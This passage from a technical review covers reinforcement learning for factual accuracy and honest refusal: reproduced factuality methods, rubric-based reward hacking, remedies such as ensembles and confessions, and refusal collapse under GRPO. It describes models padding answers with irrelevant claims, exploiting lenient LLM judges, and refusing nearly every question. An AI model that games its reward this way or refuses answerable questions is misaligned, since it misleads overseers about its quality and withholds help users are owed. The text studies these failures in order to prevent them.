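| No training | 3.4% | 15.4% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 27.6 | 28.3% |
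| FLAME | 3.2% | 11.7% | 85.1% | 42.4% | 23.5 | 29.4% |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 15.5% | 81.3% | 43.5% | 27.1 | 28.4% |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 14.6% | 82.2% | 40.3% | 29.8 | 23.7% |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 53.4% | 41.4% | 23.1% | 25.4 | 30.1% |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 0.6 | 37.2% |

Only two results on these tests were significantly better than the untrained model's, both on biographies. FAITH scored 37.2%, with answers that averaged less than one claim. FactGRPO made a small gain, from 0.325 to 0.342, on a score that combines precision with the number of supported claims. That gain was no longer significant when the researchers raised the number of claims needed for full marks from 20 to 23.

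FactGRPO raised SimpleQA accuracy by 1.8 points, but wrong answers more than tripled because the model declined far less often. At L = 1, the score per 100 questions fell from −12 to −48.

About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained claims that were true but irrelevant. In an earlier run of the method, the model was asked about a garden designer named Diego Suarez. It answered that it had no information about him and then described what garden designers do, and the precision term gave this response 0.93. Irrelevant claims were at least as common with the other methods that wrote long answers, appearing in up to 46% of biographies, so FactGRPO's reward didn't create the habit, but it was higher for responses with more irrelevant claims.

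FAITH learned from question-answering data with very short reference answers, and the average length of its biographies fell from 274 words to 3 after supervised training. PPO didn't restore the length. FAITH also never refused in the common SimpleQA test and almost never in its original one, even though its own estimates marked 17–56% of the questions in the original tests as unknown and the model was told when it didn't know an answer.

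**Refusals left out of the denominator.** KnowRL reports that its released model's SimpleQA score rose from 1.92% to 4.56% with training. The reproduction found a similar rise on 500 questions, from 2.00% to 5.71%. But before training, the model answered 449 questions and got nine right, and afterwards it answered 35 and got two right. The score rose because it excludes refusals, which went from 10.2% of questions to 93.0%. The newly trained version in the table did not drift into mass refusal.

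KnowRL's code also contained a simpler fault. It removed an opening tag before checking the facts in the model's reasoning, which cut the average number of facts found from 11.8 to 5.3. The checker found no facts in two fifths of responses. Repairing the tag restored this part of the reward, but a developer watching only the total reward might never have noticed that this part was missing.

FLAME and FactAlign had no such dramatic flaw. In its original set-up, FLAME still improved biographies, but its answers won 37.7% of helpfulness comparisons with ordinary training, against a published 51.2%. FactAlign's released model beat its starting point by 2.68 points on a combined score of precision and detail (95% interval 1.28 to 4.15). A new training run without the original's general preference data lowered that score, so the improvement may depend on the data as much as on the method.

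Chen and colleagues reported a rise of 21.2 points in biography precision, but the rerun gained only 1.1. This gap is weaker evidence against their method than it seems, because the rerun used 400 training steps, about a tenth of the original number, and trained a small add-on instead of the whole model. The researchers who ran it say that it tests a tenth of the training budget, not the method itself. All the methods in the common comparison had one training run each, mostly with smaller budgets than in the original papers.

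The measurements were also uncertain. Checking biography claims against Wikipedia instead of web search lowered precision by about 20 points and changed the ranking of the methods. Two of the authors checked 300 claims by hand and jointly confirmed 97% of VeriScore's "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. They also confirmed only 55% of the automatic relevance check's "irrelevant" labels, so the 36% figure for FactGRPO's biographies is probably too high.

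### Rubric scores that rise while facts get worse

A rubric lists weighted criteria for each prompt. An LLM judge decides which ones the answer meets, and the reward is their share of the total weight. For the Canberra question, one criterion might be "states that parliament moved from Melbourne to Canberra in 1927".

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with rubric-based rewards on medical and science questions. They used the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the judge in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. They then checked the results with three newer models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

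Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met and measured the share that all three checkers rejected. With the weaker judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the stronger judge, it stayed at 15–21% on medical questions and 19–28% on science. The weaker judge's reward rose until the end of training, so it did not show that progress had stopped.

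The judges made three kinds of mistake about equally often. They accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, treated an implied claim as if the answer had stated it, or accepted a related statement in place of the required one. For the Canberra criterion, a judge might credit an answer that mentions the move but gives the wrong year. The weaker judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but in nearly the same proportions.

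A better judge doesn't help if the rubric is incomplete. After medical training with the stronger judge, the three checkers preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they followed the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a warning or a format, while less than 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. Longer answers with more claims met more of the criteria for including something, but also contained more incorrect claims. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that this is a correlation, and they didn't test whether changing the weights would fix the problem. They also ran each training set-up only once.

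These rubrics work poorly for honest refusals. A bare "I don't know" includes almost none of the listed content, so it could usually earn no more than about a tenth of the reward, even when it was warranted. A developer could add a criterion that rewards admitting ignorance, but the judge would then have to distinguish justified admissions from unjustified ones.

Testing for such weaknesses before a real training run may become easier. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test system that adds biases to a judge so researchers can see how each one leads to reward hacking. It also includes an automated detector for reward hacking in rubric-based training.

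### What the remedies stop, and what gets past them

**Stopping early** limits how far the policy can exploit the scorer, but the developer needs a signal other than the score to decide when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues used the policy itself to get one. They sampled responses with the rubric in the prompt, then measured how much less probable the policy found those responses without it. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it, and it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the three checkers' score. The gap can't reveal a flaw in the rubric, though, because it measures only how well the policy has learned that rubric.

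**Ensembles** score each answer with several separately trained reward models. An uncertainty penalty lowers the score when they disagree:

penalised score = mean − k × standard deviation

Suppose three scorers rate two of the Canberra answers, and k = 1:

| Answer | Three scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1927." | 1.6, 1.5, 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.08 | 1.42 |
| The 1913 answer | 2.6, 1.2, 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

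The 1913 answer has the higher mean because one scorer badly overrates it. The penalty corrects this, but it can't correct a mistake that all three scorers make. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because their members shared some errors. The similar mistakes of Mahmoud and colleagues' two judges also suggest that scorers can share errors. Scorers built from one language model also share its gaps in knowledge, which a conservative reward model addresses more directly.

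Sharma and colleagues tried a simpler correction. Before scoring a reply, they added an exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. The Claude 2 reward model then selected fewer sycophantic replies, but it still performed much worse than the ideal scorer.

**An all-or-nothing reward** is 1 if a check against retrieved documents finds no error in the answer, and 0 otherwise. This removes the incentive to add true but irrelevant facts. Suppose each claim independently has a 95% chance of being correct. Going from 10 claims to 20 lowers the chance of a perfect answer from 60% to 36%, while the precision term in Chen and colleagues' reward would rise from 0.86 to 0.90 on average. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, a 2025 paper on this kind of reward, reports 39.3% fewer hallucinations in open-ended answers. This result is self-reported, as were the gains of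 the five reproduced methods.

The safest way for a policy to avoid errors is to say very little. This reward alone would give "I don't know" full marks, as TruthfulQA's measure of truth does, so training also needs something to keep the policy answering, such as a KL penalty or a separate reward for usefulness. The check can also miss an error that no retrieved document contradicts, or accept one that a document repeats.

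A model can be rewarded separately for reporting honestly on its own answer, as in OpenAI's December 2025 work on confessions. Admitting that it guessed then doesn't lower its reward for the answer, and a system could use the admission to withhold the answer.

The confession doesn't correct the answer, and it can reveal only what the model can recognise. A policy that writes "1913" in nine of twenty samples and other years in the rest could truthfully report that it was guessing, but one that has wrongly learned 1913 and writes it every time would have no guessing to report. The confession also needs its own scorer, and training may exploit any mistakes that scorer makes.

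## Why do some models trained this way refuse everything, or nothing?

Under the payoff rule, rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for an error should teach a model to refuse only the questions it would probably get wrong. This is roughly what happened in the TruthRL experiments by Wei and colleagues. Other teams used similar rewards but got refusal collapse, in which a model refuses nearly every question, including those it can answer. The outcome seems to depend heavily on how often the model is right when training starts, and on how many of its correct answers the grader marks as correct.

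### A ternary reward that worked

Wei and colleagues trained with GRPO on questions from CRAG, a benchmark that comes with up to 50 web pages per question. An LLM judge graded each answer by comparing it with a stored reference. The table shows the results, in percentages, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on CRAG's test questions with the web pages supplied.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Correct minus wrong |
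|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 | 5.3 |
| Binary reward | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 | 20.8 |
| Refusal earns −0.5 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 | 30.8 |
| Refusal earns 0 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 37.2 |
| Refusal earns 0.5 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 | 34.7 |
| Refusal earns 0, program as grader | 0.0 | 3.6 | 96.4 | −3.6 |

With the binary reward, the model refused almost nothing. With a refusal reward of 0, it made less than half as many errors as before training and also gave more correct answers. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for a refusal, but in their measure one error cancels one correct answer. If an error cancelled three, the model trained with a refusal reward of 0.5 would score higher.

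The refusals also seem to have been mostly warranted. The model refused 84.5% of a set of hard questions that almost no method could answer, but only 2.7% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems, which it could usually solve. A model trained by supervised learning on fixed "I don't know" labels refused 91.3% of the same mathematics problems, so supervised training, like reinforcement learning, can produce a model that refuses too much.

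In the last row of the table, the reward was the same but a simple program replaced the LLM judge, and the model stopped answering, probably because the program rejected correct answers with unexpected wording. If a model is right 60% of the time and the program accepts only two thirds of its correct answers, answering earns −0.2 on average instead of +0.2, so refusing becomes the better choice.

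### How a group of eight drifts towards refusal

GRPO scores each response relative to the others in its group, so a refusal can score higher when it is sampled alongside wrong answers. Suppose a policy responds to one question eight times, with six wrong answers that each get a reward of −1 and two refusals that each get 0. The average reward is −0.75, so each refusal is 0.75 above the average and each wrong answer is 0.25 below it. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation, 0.43, gives the first row of this table.

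| Group of eight | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 wrong, 2 refusals | none | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| 1 correct, 5 wrong, 2 refusals | +2.12 | −0.71 | +0.71 |
| 1 correct, 7 refusals | +2.65 | none | −0.38 |
| 1 wrong, 7 refusals | none | −2.65 | +0.38 |
| 8 refusals | none | none | 0 |

Training on the first group makes refusing more likely, even if the policy could have learned the answer. A policy that is right 10% of the time will get six answers in a row wrong about 53% of the time. Those groups look the same as groups from a question it could never answer.

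If an answer is correct, GRPO reinforces it strongly, as in the second row. But the more often the policy refuses, the less likely it is to produce a correct answer. At 10% accuracy, six attempts include at least one correct answer 47% of the time, but two attempts do so only 19% of the time.

When all eight responses in a group are refusals, every reward equals the group average, so the rewards provide no signal for updating the policy. A policy that refuses 99% of the time produces such a group 92% of the time. It may still be able to answer correctly, but it rarely does, so training has few correct answers to reward.

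In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this the "abstention trap". In a pilot study, they trained a Llama model on Natural Questions and checked its answers against reference answers. Refusals soon fell to zero with a binary reward, but rose rapidly with the ternary reward while accuracy declined. They report that models trained with the ternary reward often end up refusing every question. They also sorted the response groups of two models on two datasets. Among the groups that contained both refusals and answers, the most common type had no correct answer.

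Training doesn't always push a model all the way to refusing everything or nothing. In Gao and colleagues' main results, a Llama model trained with the ternary reward refused 53.6% of Natural Questions and got 34.9% right. Qwen2.5-7B refused 83.0% and got 11.9% right, about half as many as before training.

### Why the KL penalty doesn't prevent collapse

The KL penalty should pull a policy back when it moves too far from its starting point. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show why this fails for refusals. Let P be the probability that the policy answers a question, v the log-odds of answering, and v₀ the log-odds before training. In their simplest model, training changes v at a rate of:

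P(1 − P) × [ average reward for answering − β(v − v₀) ]

The term with β is the KL penalty's pull back toward the starting policy. Every term is multiplied by P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when P is 50% but only about 0.0001 when P is 0.01%. For a policy that started out answering 88% of the time, the pull is more than 400 times weaker at P = 0.01% than at P = 50%, even though the policy has moved much further from its starting point. The effect of the reward for correct answers also shrinks in proportion to P(1 − P).

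Their proof of collapse needs three conditions:

- Answering every question loses points on average. With a penalty of L for errors, this means that average accuracy is below L/(1 + L).
- The decision to answer depends on something that all the questions share, so learning to refuse hard questions also makes the model refuse easy ones.
- Refusing is one of the actions the model can take during training.

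Suppose a policy is 90% accurate on half the questions and 20% accurate on the other half, and L = 4.5. Answering earns an average of +0.45 on an easy question and −3.4 on a hard one. The best policy answers only the easy half, but if one shared setting controls both decisions, the hard questions push it towards refusal much more strongly than the easy ones push it towards answering. With L = 1, average accuracy (55%) would exceed the 50% break-even point, so the first condition would fail.

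During the collapse, the average reward rises towards 0 because refusals replace answers that were losing points. A developer watching only the average reward would see steady improvement. Che and colleagues prove that the remaining loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time.

They then tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using trivia questions, a program to grade the answers and three random seeds. The model had to choose between answering and refusing with its first token. For 500 questions that it usually got right, the median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time.

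A control run removed the reward signal from the hard questions and kept everything else the same. The median stayed at 100%, so the hard questions had caused the model to refuse the easy ones. These runs didn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so collapse doesn't require that step of GRPO.

A collapsed model can recover, but slowly. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability of answering fell by step 10 and stayed near 0.01% for about 6,000 steps. It then partly recovered, to an average of 65% on these questions.

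GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also cause the opposite problem. When a group contains one answer and seven refusals, the answer's normalised reward is +2.65 if it is correct and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty for errors, L. A developer who sets L = 9 to make the model cautious in effect trains with L = 1 on such groups. If the model gets a question right 60% of the time, this pushes it towards answering, even though the developer intended it to answer only when its accuracy is above 90%.

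### Why TruthRL may have escaped

Che and colleagues suggest two reasons why TruthRL didn't collapse. It used L = 1, so the division didn't change the effective penalty. Its training questions also came with web pages, which probably made the model accurate enough that answering everything didn't lose points. They didn't test this explanation, and they warn that a rising reward could also mean a collapse is in progress.

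The published figures support the second reason. Before training, 53% of the Llama model's attempted answers on the CRAG test were correct, just above the break-even point of 50%. If the matching program rejected even a small share of those correct answers, measured accuracy would have fallen below 50%, which may be why that run collapsed.

The two small models that Jha and colleagues trained with the same three rewards also fit the pattern. The one that ended up refusing most questions started just below 50% accuracy, and the other started well above it. Two models are weak evidence, but it is easy to measure a model's average accuracy before training and compare it with L/(1 + L).

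### A threshold that moves during training

Accuracy usually changes during training, so a policy that starts below the break-even point may not stay there. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied what happens near that point. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K problems, checked its answers against reference answers, and gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −L for an error.

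Before training, 70.1% of the model's attempted answers were correct. By Chow's rule, the largest penalty at which answering everything still pays is:

L = p/(1 − p) = 0.701/0.299 ≈ 2.34

The run with a penalty about 1.25 times the threshold (L ≈ 2.9) kept answering. At about four times the threshold (L ≈ 9.4), both runs collapsed, and the model answered at most 3% of the test problems. With that penalty, the model should still answer any problem it gets right more than 90% of the time, so 3% is far too few if it solves some problems almost every time.

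The model avoided refusing everything under the smaller penalty because it needed only a small improvement in accuracy. At L = 2.9, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing once accuracy reaches about 75%, less than five percentage points above where the model started. At L = 9.4, it would have needed about 90%. Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race in which the policy has to improve before it refuses so often that it can no longer learn from answering.

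They tested this explanation on logic puzzles rather than on refusals. The model could claim without proof that a conclusion followed from the given facts and rules, which always earned a small reward. It could also try to show that the conclusion didn't follow, which earned a larger reward, but only if a program accepted the demonstration. The unproved claim is the safe option, like "I don't know" in the mathematics experiment.

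For comparison, they replaced the program with a lottery that rewarded demonstrations at random, at the untrained model's success rate. Both gave the same average reward at the start, but only the program's reward rose as the model improved. They ran nine matched pairs, with rewards that initially favoured the safe option. With the program, five models kept attempting demonstrations, two ended in between and two collapsed. All nine models trained with the lottery collapsed.

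They ran no lottery for the mathematics problems and tested the smaller penalty there in only one run. The race is therefore a plausible explanation for that run's survival, but they haven't shown it is correct.

### A model that never reaches its answer

A model can also stop answering without having learned to refuse. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions, using a reward program that counted case citations, legal terms and words but ignored correctness. The share of responses with a committed answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%, and overall accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%.

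The training logs suggest that the model ran out of room to answer, a simpler cause than the "strategic abstention" in the paper's title. The model had to put its answer on the last line, and each response was limited to 256 tokens (words or parts of words). The reward rose with length up to about 308 words, more than the limit allowed. In the second half of training, responses averaged 250 tokens, so many probably ended before the answer line. Sahoo and Shenk say they can't yet tell whether the model learned to avoid committing itself or ran out of room. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would help settle this.

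This isn't an honest refusal in either case. The model never gave a response such as "I don't know", and the reward didn't depend on the model's knowledge. After training, 65.7% of its answers were correct, compared with 55.6% before, but that is based on only about 35 answers. In a smaller test, the share of correct answers fell from 54.2% to 20.0%, with only five answers after training.

A learned reward model that favours long answers could train a model to write until it hits the length limit without giving an answer. A grader that treats every missing answer as a refusal would then record the model as extremely cautious. Developers should therefore count explicit refusals separately from responses with no answer, and check how many responses hit the length limit.

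### Warming up before refusals earn anything

*To Answer or to Abstain* provides the clearest evidence for a supervised warm-up. A Qwen2.5-7B model searched Wikipedia for answers, and an LLM judge graded them. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0. Some runs began with a warm-up on 5,000 examples of a stronger model's searches. The table shows average percentages over three sets of questions, and its last column shows the score per 100 questions at L = 1.

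| Start | Refusal reward | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warm-up | 0 | 49.3 | 49.0 | 1.7 | +0.3 |
| No warm-up | 0.05 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 99.9 | −0.1 |
| No warm-up | based on ability, γ = 0.2 | 45.9 | 29.5 | 24.6 | +16.4 |
| Warm-up | 0 | 55.2 | 43.6 | 1.2 | +11.6 |
| Warm-up | 0.2 | 48.8 | 27.3 | 23.9 | +21.5 |
| Warm-up | 0.6 | 43.8 | 14.1 | 42.1 | +29.7 |
| Warm-up | based on ability, γ = 0.2 | 52.9 | 27.9 | 19.2 | +25.0 |
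| Warm-up | based on ability, γ = 1 | 45.8 | 15.9 | 38.3 | +29.9 |

Without a warm-up, a refusal reward of just 0.05 made the model refuse almost everything. Under Chow's rule, it should have refused only questions it had less than a 5% chance of getting right. GRPO's normalisation helps explain this. In a group with six wrong answers at 0 and two refusals at 0.05, each refusal gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as if the refusal reward were 1. A tiny reward is therefore as strong as a large one in any group without a correct answer, and a model that hasn't yet learned to search probably produces many such groups.

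After the warm-up, a reward four times as large led to a refusal rate of only 23.9%. The warm-up taught the model to search well, so it probably helped mainly by making correct answers more common from the start.

Adding unanswerable questions didn't reliably control how often the model refused either. When they made up 30% of the training questions, the model refused 52.2% of the test questions if trained without a warm-up and 1.8% if trained with one.

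### Rewards tied to estimated ability

In the ability-based rows, the reward for refusing is 1 − p^γ, where p is the model's estimated chance of answering correctly and γ is the "courage" factor. For the Canberra question, with p = 0.25, a refusal earns 0.75 if γ = 1 but only 0.24 if γ = 0.2. If every response in the batch is a refusal, the penalty for refusing too often lowers the reward to −1.

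The ability-based reward prevented collapse even without a warm-up. With a warm-up, its advantage over a fixed reward was much smaller. At L = 1, the best fixed reward in the table scores +29.7 and the best ability-based reward scores +29.9. The penalty also has to take effect early, because a group of eight refusals that each earn −1 gives GRPO no more training signal than a group that each earn 0.

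KARL uses the current group of responses to estimate the model's ability to answer a question. If at least one response is correct, refusals and wrong answers both earn −1. If none is correct, refusals earn +1. Used alone, this reward would still push the policy towards refusal in the group with six wrong answers. KARL therefore starts with a stage in which, for part of the data, correct answers earn 1 and all other responses earn 0, so groups in that part with no correct answer don't affect the policy. Only the second stage applies the ability-based reward to every question.

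On Natural Questions, the Llama model trained with KARL answered 42.7% of questions correctly and 16.7% incorrectly, compared with 34.9% and 11.5% with the ternary reward. That is 7.8 more correct answers and 5.2 more errors per 100 questions, so KARL is better only if avoiding an error is worth less than 1.5 correct answers. KARL's rule favours answering because it scores a refusal no higher than an error when any of eight attempts is correct, which happens 90% of the time for a model that is right a quarter of the time.

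### Reweighting the refusals

TIAR, the method by Pan and colleagues, also uses the group to estimate difficulty, but it isn't designed to prevent collapse. In the group with six wrong answers and two refusals, no attempt succeeded, so TIAR adds 1 to each refusal's normalised reward. This raises it from 1.73 to 2.73 and strengthens the early push towards refusal.

Training with the fixed ternary reward didn't collapse in their experiments either. They trained for 20 steps on 656 CRAG questions. The same LLM judge set the rewards and graded the test answers, and it agrees with human graders 82.3% of the time. In the abstract, they claim the best F1 scores in five of six question categories, but in the results section they name only one category for Llama and two for Qwen.

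TIAR was also sensitive to the size of the adjustment. Full strength gave the best average F1, and half strength was competitive on a smaller set of tests, but at a strength of 0.3 both F1 and accuracy collapsed. Each setting was run only once, so the collapse could be due to the setting or to chance.

### Starting generously, or taking refusal out of training

If accuracy has to rise before a strict penalty is safe, a developer can start with a mild penalty and tighten it later. Bottman and Oblomkov tried this on their harder logic puzzles. They first rewarded a model only for arguments the program accepted, then switched to rewards under which the original model did badly. In three runs, the model trained in two stages gave the honest verdict at least 67% of the time throughout. Without the first stage, that share fell to between 4% and 15%, then recovered only to between 20% and 47%.

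For refusals, this would mean starting with a small L and raising it only when accuracy is above the new break-even point, L/(1 + L). A model that reaches 80% accuracy, for example, could move to L = 3, where the break-even point is 75%. Bottman and Oblomkov tested the schedule only on puzzles graded by a program.

Che and colleagues propose removing refusal from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence during training, and the system withholds low-confidence answers only once people are using it. The reward combines correctness with a Brier score, as in RLCR, but gives correctness twice the weight. On the mixture of questions that had caused collapse, the 1.5-billion-parameter model went from answering 47% of questions to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The researchers read the model's confidence from its internal activations, so they haven't shown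 that the method works when the model states its confidence in words.

### What carries over to learned scorers

The graders in this section's experiments were programs, LLM judges with reference answers, or other checks against references. None was a reward model trained on preferences or correctness labels. Che and colleagues state that their claims apply only to grading by a program.

The group comparison works the same way with any scorer. If a reward model scores refusals above most of the policy's answers, GRPO will push the policy towards refusal, and if it scores them below most answers, GRPO will push it towards guessing. A conservative reward model could therefore contribute to collapse, while one that gives low scores to expressions of doubt could remove refusals entirely. The fixed rewards in these experiments at least gave every refusal the same value, which a learned scorer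 won't do.

For the same reason, learning wouldn't necessarily stop when all eight responses are refusals. Suppose seven of them score 0.20 and a more polite one scores 0.21. After normalisation, the polite refusal gets +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each. The policy would keep learning, but only how to word a refusal.

The lottery experiment suggests a further risk. A reward model that can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones on an unfamiliar subject gives both about the same reward, so the policy's reward doesn't rise as it becomes more accurate. Near the threshold, that policy might collapse when a policy trained with a reliable grader would recover, though nobody has tested this with a learned scorer.

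The closest evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, who trained policies using PPO with a learned reward model. Those policies kept answering many questions, so a learned scorer doesn't inevitably lead to collapse. But PPO doesn't compare responses within a group, as GRPO does, so these results don't show what would happen with GRPO.
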